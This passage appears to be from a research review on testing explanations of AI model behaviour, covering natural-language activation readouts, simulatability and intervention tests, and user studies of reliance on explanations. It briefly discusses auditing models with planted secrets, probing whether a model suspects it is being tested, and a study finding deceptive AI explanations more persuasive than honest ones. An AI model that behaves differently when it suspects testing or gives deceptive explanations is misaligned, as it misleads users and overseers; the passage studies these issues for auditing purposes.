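Simulatability is how well someone with the explanation can predict what the model does on other inputs. For example, if the email model treated the complaint as routine because the customer sounded calm, it should be more likely to escalate an angrier version. To measure simulatability, an evaluator asks a person or a language model to predict the effect of a change to the input, with and without the explanation, and then runs the email model to check the predictions. If the explanation improves the predictions, it contains usable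 information about the model's behaviour, but it may still describe the computation incorrectly.

Earlier tests of this kind mostly used hints that researchers had planted in the prompt. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, looked instead for odd behaviour in responses to ordinary prompts. In 26 of 30 responses, for example, Google's Gemma model described `randomNum(10, 2)` as returning numbers from 2 to 9, when it returns numbers from 2 to 11. When the investigating program, run by Claude, renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 responses contained the mistake. The original names had apparently caused it.

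The researchers turned such experiments into 1,294 claims that a particular edit would substantially change Gemma's behaviour. About half of the claims were true. Claude Opus 4.8 read each conversation and estimated the probability that the claim was true. It then made the estimate with help from an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder, which it could consult up to five times per claim.

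None of the three tools helped Claude tell true claims from false ones. Its chance of ranking a random true claim above a random false one was 0.814 with the conversation alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with the tools. GPT-5.5 didn't benefit either, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse with all three, falling from 0.793 to 0.654 with the NLA. Changing the number of consultations or the number of positions per consultation made no real difference.

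The researchers looked for a reason in the NLA's texts, which often mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. The texts Claude consulted named the feature explicitly as the cause of the behaviour for only 3 of 479 true claims. Weaker clues were more common for true claims (47 percent) than for false ones (30 percent), but they added almost nothing to what Claude could infer from the conversation.

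Some texts did lead Claude to the right answer. In one case, Gemma had wrongly explained a code snippet as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation, and Claude first attributed the mistake to the surrounding code. The NLA's texts mentioned the trick but nothing specific to the surrounding code, so Claude dropped that hypothesis. Gemma made the same mistake when given the snippet alone, which supported the revised answer.

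In another case, Gemma filled in the name of a streamer, "xqc", that the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The NLA's texts were about famous streamers, so Claude wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

The same kinds of tool did much better on models with planted secrets, where an auditor can look for something in the activations that is missing from the prompt. With ordinary behaviour, the cause is usually in the prompt, so the auditor needs to know which of its many visible features mattered, and the tools rarely showed that.

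Karvonen and colleagues tested a possible defence of NLAs, that they are meant to suggest explanations rather than choose between them. The test used four of Anthropic's case studies, including the replies in Russian and the planned rhyme. The researchers described each behaviour to two older Claude models and asked each one ten times for five possible causes. In every case, both models included the cause Anthropic had found among their first three guesses in at least 6 of the 10 attempts. This weakens the defence, although the researchers wrote the descriptions after learning the answers, which may have made the causes easier to guess.

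The comparison has limits. The tools could read the target model's activations but not change them, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment. All the claims were about edits to the prompt, so the results don't show whether the tools help with causes that no edit can isolate, such as a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested. Nobody knows how well any method could do, because some results may be impossible to predict without running the model.

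Karvonen and colleagues also used the results of such experiments to train models to predict their own behaviour. The trained models predicted this behaviour about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did from the conversation alone. But a second model trained on the same examples predicted the first model's behaviour just as well, so the researchers found no sign of the self-explanation advantage that Li, Guo and colleagues had reported for the same two models in the hint task. They also trained models to write free-text explanations. These helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong.

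### Attributions and self-written reasons

The same kind of test can compare explanations made from simpler records. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave three open models pairs of questions about the same Wikipedia passage. GPT-5-mini received the passage, the first question and the model's answer to it, then predicted the model's answer to the second question, both with and without an explanation of the first answer.

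Some explanations were reasons the model wrote itself. Others came from an attribution method that alters parts of the passage and measures how the answer changes. The table shows the percentage-point gain in exactly correct predictions, as a range across the three models.

| Explanation | Gain |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The most influential sentence, quoted in a fixed template | 9.9 to 16.9 |
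| A reason written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The most influential evidence, rewritten by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The most influential word, quoted in a fixed template | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Quoting the most influential sentence helped far more than giving the reason a model produced afterwards, which is the kind a user gets by asking a chatbot to explain itself. Turning attributions into narratives risks losing this benefit. A language model was told to rewrite the evidence as one concise, fluent sentence without adding anything, and most of the benefit disappeared. The rewrite may have left out details that GPT-5-mini needed. For the email model, quoting the most influential sentence might be more informative than a smooth paraphrase of it.

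The large gain from step-by-step reasoning is harder to interpret because the reasoning can almost give away the answer, whichever model is answering. In one case, the second question was when the "Office of Eastern Medicine" was founded, and the reasoning had already pointed out that the passage didn't mention such an office. When Hong and Roth used Llama's reasoning to predict the other two models' answers, the average gain was still 18.2 points, compared with 24.0 for Llama itself. Most of the gain therefore came from information about the passage and the questions, and less of it from information about the particular model.

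Hong and Roth used a language model as the predictor and only one set of reading questions. Their ranking of formats may not hold for people, or for decisions that depend on more than a short passage.

### Similar activations, different behaviour

*Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to run the prediction test even when an explanation reconstructs the activation well. The researchers asked two models whether a person who had posted about a moral dilemma was in the wrong, with and without a remark that the user thought so. They then held the text of a response fixed and compared the probabilities the model gave to each next word under the two prompts.

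The researchers trained a small network to edit activations halfway through the model, so that a run with one prompt would behave like a run with the other. They measured success as the share of the original difference in probabilities that the edit removed:

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\text{difference remaining after the edit}}{\text{original difference}}$$

If the original difference were 0.50 and the edit reduced it to 0.26, recovery would be 48 percent.

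One version of the network learned to reproduce the other run's activations, and another learned to reproduce its word probabilities. The first matched the activations more closely but the behaviour less closely. For a DeepSeek model, it recovered 20.4 percent of the difference in behaviour, compared with 47.8 percent for the version trained on probabilities. For Gemma, its recovery was negative, meaning that the edit made the behaviour less like the other run's than it was with no edit. Small errors in an activation can evidently change behaviour a great deal if they are in directions that the later layers use. Although the network isn't an NLA, an NLA's reconstruction score also treats all directions alike.

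### Intervening on the named state

None of the tests so far can establish that an internal state did what the explanation claims. To establish that, the evaluator has to find the state, predict how changing it will affect the model's behavior, and then change it. If the email model ignored the complaint because it treated the complaint as routine, changing that state should make the model more likely to escalate the same email. The evaluator also needs to compare the result with that of a similar-sized change elsewhere in the model, because any large disturbance might alter the decision.

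Šekrst and Geld use a study of Claude Haiku 3.5 as their standard. Researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". A map of its internal features suggested that it first identified the state as Texas. When the researchers suppressed the Texas feature and put one for California in its place, the model answered "Sacramento". They would have had no reason to expect that answer if the feature had represented only Dallas, or large southern cities.

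The features came from a simplified copy of the model, which might not match the original everywhere. But the changed answer came from the original model, so the test could have failed if the copy had been misleading. The main drawback is that researchers had to analyse each prompt largely by hand.

Im and colleagues tested an explanation of where the user's remark had its effect. Their trained network suggested the effect occurred at the question at the end of the prompt and at apparently empty parts of the response, such as spaces, line breaks and punctuation. They replaced the activations at those positions with activations from a run with the other prompt. This recovered 16.2 percent of the difference for Gemma and 19.3 percent for DeepSeek, about 2 to 8 times as much as replacing the same number of randomly chosen activations.

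The explanation therefore passed only as a partial account, because it left more than 80 percent of the remark's effect unexplained. Still, the test revealed an influence that the models seldom mentioned. A keyword search followed by a manual check found that Gemma acknowledged the remark in 4 of 500 responses and DeepSeek in 113, although the search may have missed some acknowledgments. DeepSeek's accuracy fell from 72.3 to 62.5 percent when the remark was present.

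A successful intervention can still leave it unclear what the state represents. Anthropic's researchers used an NLA to look for signs that a model suspected it was being tested. They steered the model towards and away from that suspicion and made some test prompts more realistic, and the NLA's measure changed as they expected. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state representing artificial wording or the usual format of a test would have responded in the same way. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would need a realistic prompt in the format of a test, or an artificial one that the model had good reason to think was real.

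Šekrst and Geld also suggest a less demanding routine for NLAs. An auditor edits a claim about what the state does and runs the reconstructor on both versions. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the score doesn't support the claim, and the auditor marks it as unverified. If it does change, the auditor steers the target model with the difference between the two reconstructions and checks whether its behaviour changes as the claim implies. In audits, they would record such a claim as a finding only after it passes this check.

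This procedure works only if the claim implies behaviour that the auditor can observe. "The model is treating this as routine" implies something about whether the model will escalate, but a claim about a long-term hidden motive may imply nothing about what the model will do with the email at hand.

### Which test fits which claim

One explanation can contain several kinds of claim, and passing a test for one doesn't establish the others.

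| Kind of claim | Example | Test | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the input contains | "The customer reports an injury." | Compare the claim with the email. Changing it shows whether the explainer's score would penalise a mistake. | Whether the model used the fact |
| What an attribution table contains | "Your debt ratio lowered your score." | Check the sign and rank against the table. | Whether the table is right about the model |
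| What the activations contain beyond the text | "The secret word is 'moon'." | Remove the activations and see whether the explainer does worse. | Whether the model uses the information |
| How the input affects behaviour | "The model would have escalated an angrier email." | Predict the result of the change, then run the model. | What happened inside the model |
| What an internal state does | "The model didn't escalate because it was treating the complaint as routine." | Change the state, and compare the effect with that of a similar change elsewhere. | Whether another name would fit the state equally well |
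| What the model believes or intends | "The model suspects that this is a test." | Combine interventions that would have different effects under rival descriptions. | Any rival description that nobody has tested |

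## Presenting the explanation and testing what non-experts learn

After these tests, an explanation is a list of claims, including some that passed, some that failed, and some that nobody could test. A customer who wants to know why the lender ignored her complaint can't do much with that list. Someone has to turn it into a short reply and then find out what readers learn from it.

### From readout to reply

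Suppose the customer fell in one of the lender's branches, and the email model did not escalate her complaint. An explainer reads the model's activations ten times, with some randomness. One of the readouts is:

> The message is a formal, polite complaint about a customer's injury in a fall at the Leeds branch. The model treats it as routine because its tone is calm. It predicts a refund request and aims to avoid legal liability.

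The lender compares each claim with the email and counts how many of the ten readouts contain that claim. It also reruns the email model on ten angrier versions of the email and ten calm rewordings. The model escalates nine of the angry versions and one of the calm ones.

| Claim | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The customer was injured in a fall. | It matches the email. | Keep. |
| The fall was at the Leeds branch. | The email mentions the York branch. | Cut, because it is false. |
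| The model treated the complaint as routine because of its calm tone. | The reruns support an effect of tone. Nobody has tested whether the model has a "routine" state. | Keep the effect of tone and cut the rest. |
| The model expected a refund request. | It appears in two of the ten readouts and has no basis in the email. | Cut, because it neither recurs nor passes a check. |
| The model wanted to avoid legal liability. | It appears in eight of the ten readouts, but nobody has tested it. | Cut, because repetition doesn't establish a motive. |

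The reply might then read:

> You told us that you were hurt in a fall, but our system did not mark your email as urgent. We tested ten angrier versions of your email and ten calm ones. The system marked nine of the angrier versions as urgent but only one of the calm versions, so your calm tone probably affected the result. We have not tested other possible reasons, but you can ask us to test one.

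The claim about legal liability is the hardest to leave out of the customer's explanation, because it recurs and would matter a great deal if true. But its recurrence is weak evidence, because an explainer that tends to mention lawyers would repeat the claim even if it were false. The customer can't assess it, and her solicitor might read it as an admission. It belongs in a report to an auditor, who can design an experiment to test it.

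The word "probably" in the reply is based on the reruns. The explainer's confidence would be a poor substitute, since the activation oracles that Torrielli and colleagues tested did not produce useful ratings of their own answers. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) cites several studies in which stating uncertainty reduced people's reliance on a language model. But the same warning on every letter would probably reduce reliance on correct explanations too, so the wording should vary with the evidence.

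If the customer has follow-up questions, a chatbot that can rerun the old model could tell her whether mentioning a lawyer would have helped, but not how the model represented her internally.

Many follow-up questions are easier to answer. In the 2023 experiment on dialogue, Zhang and colleagues collected 397 questions from 60 conversations about image classifiers. Most were about the basics of machine learning and how explanation methods work, which a chatbot can explain without any record of the decision. But those participants were discussing pictures of animals and objects, and someone whose complaint was rejected may ask more about her own case.

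### How errors add up

The reply makes a single claim about what influenced the model. Each further claim would add another chance of being wrong. If an explanation makes five claims, each 90 percent likely to be true, and the errors are independent, the chance that all five are true is:

$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

The chance that two such claims are both true is 81 percent. The Claude Opus 4.6 NLA was 64 percent accurate on themes, and at that rate five claims would all be true only 11 percent of the time.

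Errors are rarely independent. An explainer that mistakes the subject of an email, for example, will probably get several details wrong. In the first example, all five claims would be true 90 percent of the time if the errors always occurred together, and 50 percent of the time if no two ever did. In either case, explanations would contain an average of 0.5 false claims, and the reader wouldn't know which claims to doubt.

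Checking claims can help as much as cutting them. Suppose a check passes 95 percent of true claims and 20 percent of false ones. A claim that was 90 percent likely to be true and then passes is now

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.95}{0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.2} \approx 0.98$$

likely to be true. Five such claims would all be true about 89 percent of the time. The lender can therefore afford a longer explanation if it pays for the checks, and it may need one, since a very short letter can mislead by omission.

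### Four different outcomes

A true, short reply may still fail to help. Studies of explanations measure at least four things, and an explanation can easily do well on one and poorly on another.

Researchers can ask a customer whether she finds an explanation convincing or pleasant to read, and whether she feels that she understands the decision. Testing her understanding requires a question with a right answer, such as whether the model would have escalated the same email if it had mentioned a lawyer. Testing appropriate reliance requires a decision, to see whether staff follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, or whether customers accept correct decisions and contest mistaken ones.

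Trust ratings belong with the first two. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) reports that these ratings are increasingly criticised, partly because people misread the questions. Researchers still use them far more often than they observe behaviour. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists 29 references for trust and two for reliance. It defines reliance as willingness to hand control to the machine, which doesn't distinguish sensible reliance from reckless reliance.

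### Convincing stories

In the XAIstories project, Martens and colleagues asked 66 lay respondents whether a narrative was a convincing interpretation of a model's prediction, and they said yes in 93.2 percent of cases. Data scientists said yes in 77.8 percent of cases. The data scientists had also received the SHAP values, while the lay respondents had only the narrative and an overview of the features.

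The lay respondents therefore could not check the narrative against the attributions. The researchers asked GPT-4 for a plausible and fluent story, and the survey shows that it produced one. No group received a false narrative, so it is unknown whether a false one would also have scored 93 percent.

In a separate survey that did test comprehension, 68 people took the role of a bank employee and answered four questions about credit decisions, once with a narrative and once with a SHAP chart.

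| Question | Narrative | Chart |
|---|---|---|
| Which one-sentence summary best describes the reason for the assessment? | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| How would a change in two features probably affect the decision? | 64.7% | 48.5% |
| Which statement matches the explanation? | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| Which credit decision would you make? (share agreeing with the model) | 44.1% | 44.1% |

The first two differences were statistically significant. The large gain on the first question is probably due in part to the prompt, which told GPT-4 to end each narrative with a summary. The second question is a better test because the reader has to work something out, and the gain there was 16 percentage points. The last question measures agreement with the model, since it has no correct answer, and the narratives did not change that agreement.

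In the survey, about 72 percent of respondents preferred the narratives for speed, but on average people took about 11 percent longer to answer with a narrative than with a chart.

An older study of credit decisions had already found a gap of this kind. In *Towards making NLG a voice for interpretable Machine Learning*, Forrest, Sripada and colleagues (2018) recruited 39 people, most of them men with degrees. Sixteen received a table of LIME attributions for a refused credit application, and 23 received the same information as text, which a program generated from templates without a language model.

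People with the text rated their own understanding higher, at 4.35 out of 5 compared with 3.63 for people with the table. But they were much worse at picking out the features that had counted in the applicant's favour, scoring 64 percent compared with 90 percent. They were better at recognising that the decision had not been close, perhaps because the text gave the overall balance as 81 percent to 19, while readers of the table had to add it up. The two groups did not differ significantly in identifying the most influential feature.

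The researchers deliberately chose an applicant whom the model rejected even though the data listed him as a good risk. They did not ask participants whether he should challenge the decision, though that question would have come closest to measuring what an applicant needs. They suggest it for future work.

Later studies have larger samples but often rely on ratings again. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) gave 128 people charts from five explanation methods, with and without text written by GPT-5.6 Sol. The text raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and perceived trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales. The gains appeared in all seven scenarios and were largest for people with the least experience of such charts.

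This is good evidence that lay readers welcome the text. Truss and colleagues also report that trust in the system rose partly because people felt they understood more. That would be worrying if they were mistaken, but the study measured only ratings and time spent on the page, so we can't tell whether they were.

### What conversation adds

The 2023 experiment by Zhang and colleagues measured both how well participants felt they understood and how well they actually did. Participants looked at five images that three neural networks had classified identically, along with an explanation of each network's answer. They then had to choose the network that would be most accurate on new images. Half then spent about 15 minutes talking online with what they believed was a chatbot, and the other half reread the explanations for 15 minutes.

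| Explanation method | Correct choices, conversation group | Correct choices, reading group |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 38% before, 53% after | 37% before, 40% after |
| Grad-CAM (a heat map of important regions) | 82% before, 92% after | 81% before, 79% after |

Guessing among three networks would be right 33 percent of the time, so people had learned almost nothing from LIME before the conversation. People's ratings of their own understanding were a poor guide to how well they chose. After the conversation, the two groups gave almost equal ratings, 5.30 and 5.43 out of 7, although one group chose correctly about half the time and the other nine times out of ten.

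Human experts operated the chatbot, so the result is closer to an upper limit for a language model than a forecast of its performance. The researchers also picked images for which the better network had the more sensible explanation. That suited their purpose, but it meant participants could do well by choosing whichever explanation looked most reasonable, a strategy that would fail if a false explanation were fluent.

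TalkToModel, by Slack and colleagues, is a dialogue system for asking questions about models that predict diabetes, rearrest or loan default. Its replies come from templates and cover a limited set of questions, which leaves little room for made-up answers. According to the summary in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), most participants preferred TalkToModel and performed better with it.

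Replacing the templates with a language model makes the conversation more natural, but lay readers may not notice the model's errors. Feustel, Rach and colleagues compared template and language-model replies to real questions about credit and diabetes predictions in *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*. Nine experts and eleven lay people rated the replies from 1 to 5. They could see the original explanation and were told to mark any added information as incorrect.

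For replies based on SHAP values, the experts rated the language model's replies 2.35 for factual correctness and the templates' replies 4.55. The researchers had flipped the chart's axis to make it easier for people to read, and the language model sometimes interpreted the colours in the usual way despite its instructions. Lay raters gave the language model's replies 3.29 and the templates' replies 3.91, a difference that could be due to chance, but they preferred the language model's replies.

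The study is small, and the raters hardly agreed about factual correctness, even within each group. But it is a rare test of how lay people react to errors that arose naturally in a language model's output.

### Relying on wrong outputs

A reader who misses a mistake in an explanation may not be harmed if she would have made the same decision anyway. The more important experiments therefore measure what readers decide, especially when the AI system is wrong.

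In a study by He and colleagues, 306 people each reviewed ten loan applications. They first judged alone whether each applicant was creditworthy, then judged again after seeing advice from a model that was right 70 percent of the time. One group got only the advice. The others could also explore explanations, including SHAP values and what-if tests, through a dashboard, a menu-driven chatbot, a version of that chatbot that asked people to reconsider their own reasons, or a chatbot powered by GPT-4.

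Because participants answered twice, the researchers could separate two kinds of good judgement:

$$\text{self-reliance} = \frac{\text{cases in which the person kept a right answer}}{\text{cases in which the person was right and the advice was wrong}}$$

$$\text{AI reliance} = \frac{\text{cases in which the person switched to the right answer}}{\text{cases in which the person was wrong and the advice was right}}$$

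| Group | Self-reliance | AI reliance | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 0.57 | 0.35 | 62% |
| Dashboard | 0.29 | 0.50 | 65% |
| Menu-driven chatbot | 0.23 | 0.60 | 67% |
| Chatbot that prompted reflection | 0.26 | 0.52 | 64% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 0.11 | 0.48 | 63% |

When people had been right and the model's advice was wrong, those who saw only the advice kept their answer more than half the time, while those who used the GPT-4 chatbot kept it about one time in nine. Every kind of explanation significantly lowered this self-reliance, and it was also significantly lower with the GPT-4 chatbot than with the dashboard. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between groups, because people given explanations also accepted more of the correct advice. Every group's accuracy was below the 70 percent it would have reached by always following the model.

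The evidence on understanding is weaker than the evidence on reliance. According to the abstract, the conversational interface gave people a better understanding of the system, but the study found no significant difference between the dashboard and the menu-driven chatbots in how well people felt they understood it. The GPT-4 group scored lowest on the objective measure, which compared the three features people called most important to their decision with the model's SHAP ranking. Someone who understood the model perfectly but disagreed with it would also have scored badly.

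The GPT-4 condition was added to the registered plan later, and its participants spent 62 minutes on the study, compared with 22 for the advice-only group. Fatigue may explain part of the result, but it can't explain the drop for the dashboard group, which took 34 minutes.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from a larger experiment. In it, 320 people predicted whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned above a certain income. GPT-4o gave them a prediction, either alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. The explanations came from GPT-4o itself, not from feature attributions.

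Explanations did not significantly change participants' accuracy. Participants followed the prediction significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none, even though they learned after each case whether they had been right. An exploratory analysis suggests that much of this increase came from following wrong predictions. The extremely persuasive explanations did not increase reliance further, but they slowed participants down.

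*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), however, found that explanations helped people judge answers to reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. With a language model's explanation, people agreed with 89.2 percent of correct answers and recovered from 47.5 percent of wrong ones, compared with 62.5 and 27.5 percent when they saw only the answer. Explanations by human experts helped less than the language model's.

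The difference between tasks may explain the conflict. An LSAT question contains all the information needed to answer it, so a reader can follow the argument and spot a bad step. A loan file doesn't show whether the applicant will repay, and a sensible remark about the applicant's income can support a wrong prediction as easily as a right one. Even on the LSAT questions, people accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

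Even a faithful explanation can lead the lender's loan officer to approve a wrong refusal. The chatbot can give exactly the reasons the model used, and those reasons make the refusal look carefully considered.

Deliberately false explanations can do more damage. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) collected 23,840 ratings from 1,192 people who judged true and false news headlines before and after receiving GPT-3's verdict. Some received only a deceptive verdict, and others also received a deceptive explanation, which let the researchers separate the effect of the explanation from that of the verdict. Deceptive explanations were more convincing than honest ones. The explanations were about the headlines, but the design would also work for explanations of a model's computation.

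*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides remedies into those that get people to consider the evidence for themselves and those that help them judge how reliable the system is. The chatbot that prompted reflection belongs to the first group, and it did not significantly help He and colleagues' participants. The second group may be more promising for a loan officer, because an error rate for similar cases, unlike an account of the model's reasons, gives a reason to doubt a particular output.

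### Have lay readers tested activation readouts?

Almost all this evidence comes from studies of feature attributions, templates or a language model's own stated reasons. No published study appears to have tested what lay readers learn from free text that an explainer wrote from a model's activations.

The closest case, *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), describes a tool for people who design their own chatbots by writing instructions for them. The tool compares the model's activation at the end of the instructions with directions for traits such as empathy, toxicity and sycophancy. A circular chart then shows how strongly the chatbot is likely to express each trait.

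In an online study, participants' expectations differed from the tool's readings for 11 of the 15 traits the researchers could analyse. The participants weren't necessarily wrong about the chatbot's behaviour, since the readings are predictions too. They liked the tool's chart, and it raised their trust in the chatbot, but it did not change how they revised their designs.

CW-Net's concept labels helped a group that included non-experts, but those labels were short and fixed, and the planner had to use the concepts behind them. An NLA instead writes a paragraph whose wording varies, and the model it explains doesn't necessarily use the concepts in that paragraph.

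### A study design to copy

The lender could fill part of this gap with its own email model. It would recruit people without technical training to decide which complaints need urgent attention, and randomly assign each person to one of five groups. Every group would receive the model's decision.

| Group | Added to the model's decision |
|---|---|
| Decision only | Nothing |
| Quotation | The most influential sentence of the email, in a fixed template |
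| Checked readout | Text written from the activations, in which every claim about the model has passed a rerun |
| Text without activations | Text by the same language model, which received only the email and the decision |
| Fluent but false | Text that gives a reason the reruns have ruled out |

The last three texts need the same length, tone and stated certainty. Otherwise, people might distrust the false one because it is vague or overconfident. The false reason should also be plausible, such as that the customer didn't ask for anything specific.

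Each participant works through 20 old emails that experienced staff have already classified. The model should be wrong about eight of them. If a participant is initially right about two-thirds of those eight, about five cases can show whether she gives up a right answer. More errors would improve the measurements but might make participants more suspicious of the model than they would be at work.

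For each email, the participant:

1. decides alone whether it is urgent;
2. receives the model's decision and her group's text;
3. decides again;
4. predicts what the model would do with an edited version of the email.

The lender has already run the model on the edited versions, so it knows the correct answers. No edit should repeat a rerun mentioned in the text, because then the question would test only whether the participant had read it. Participants get no feedback until the end, when they also rate how much they liked the text and how well they understood the model.

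This gives a separate measure for each outcome: two ratings, the share of correct predictions, and the self-reliance and AI reliance scores. The lender should choose its main measure in advance, because with so many comparisons, one or two will look impressive by chance.

It also needs enough people. A common rule of thumb for the number in each group is

$$n \approx \frac{16s^2}{d^2}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores and $d$ is the smallest difference worth detecting. This gives an 80 percent chance of finding a real difference of that size. Self-reliance scores vary widely between people. With a standard deviation of 0.40, which is within the range that He and colleagues found, detecting a difference of 0.15 takes about 114 people per group, or 570 in all. Groups of about 61, the size in their study, can reliably detect only differences of 0.20 or more.

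If people rate the false text as highly as the checked readout, high ratings are no evidence that an explanation is true. If they also predict the model's behavior equally well with either, they aren't learning from the content. People given the checked readout must also predict better than the decision-only group, because doing better than the false group may only mean that the checked readout didn't mislead them.

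Participants have to consent to being shown material that may be misleading, and the researchers should correct the false reasons afterwards. Because the emails are old, no customer is affected.

The comparison with text that a language model wrote from the email alone, without activations, matters most for the budget. If people do just as well with that text, the lender has no reason to pay for using activations in its replies to customers.
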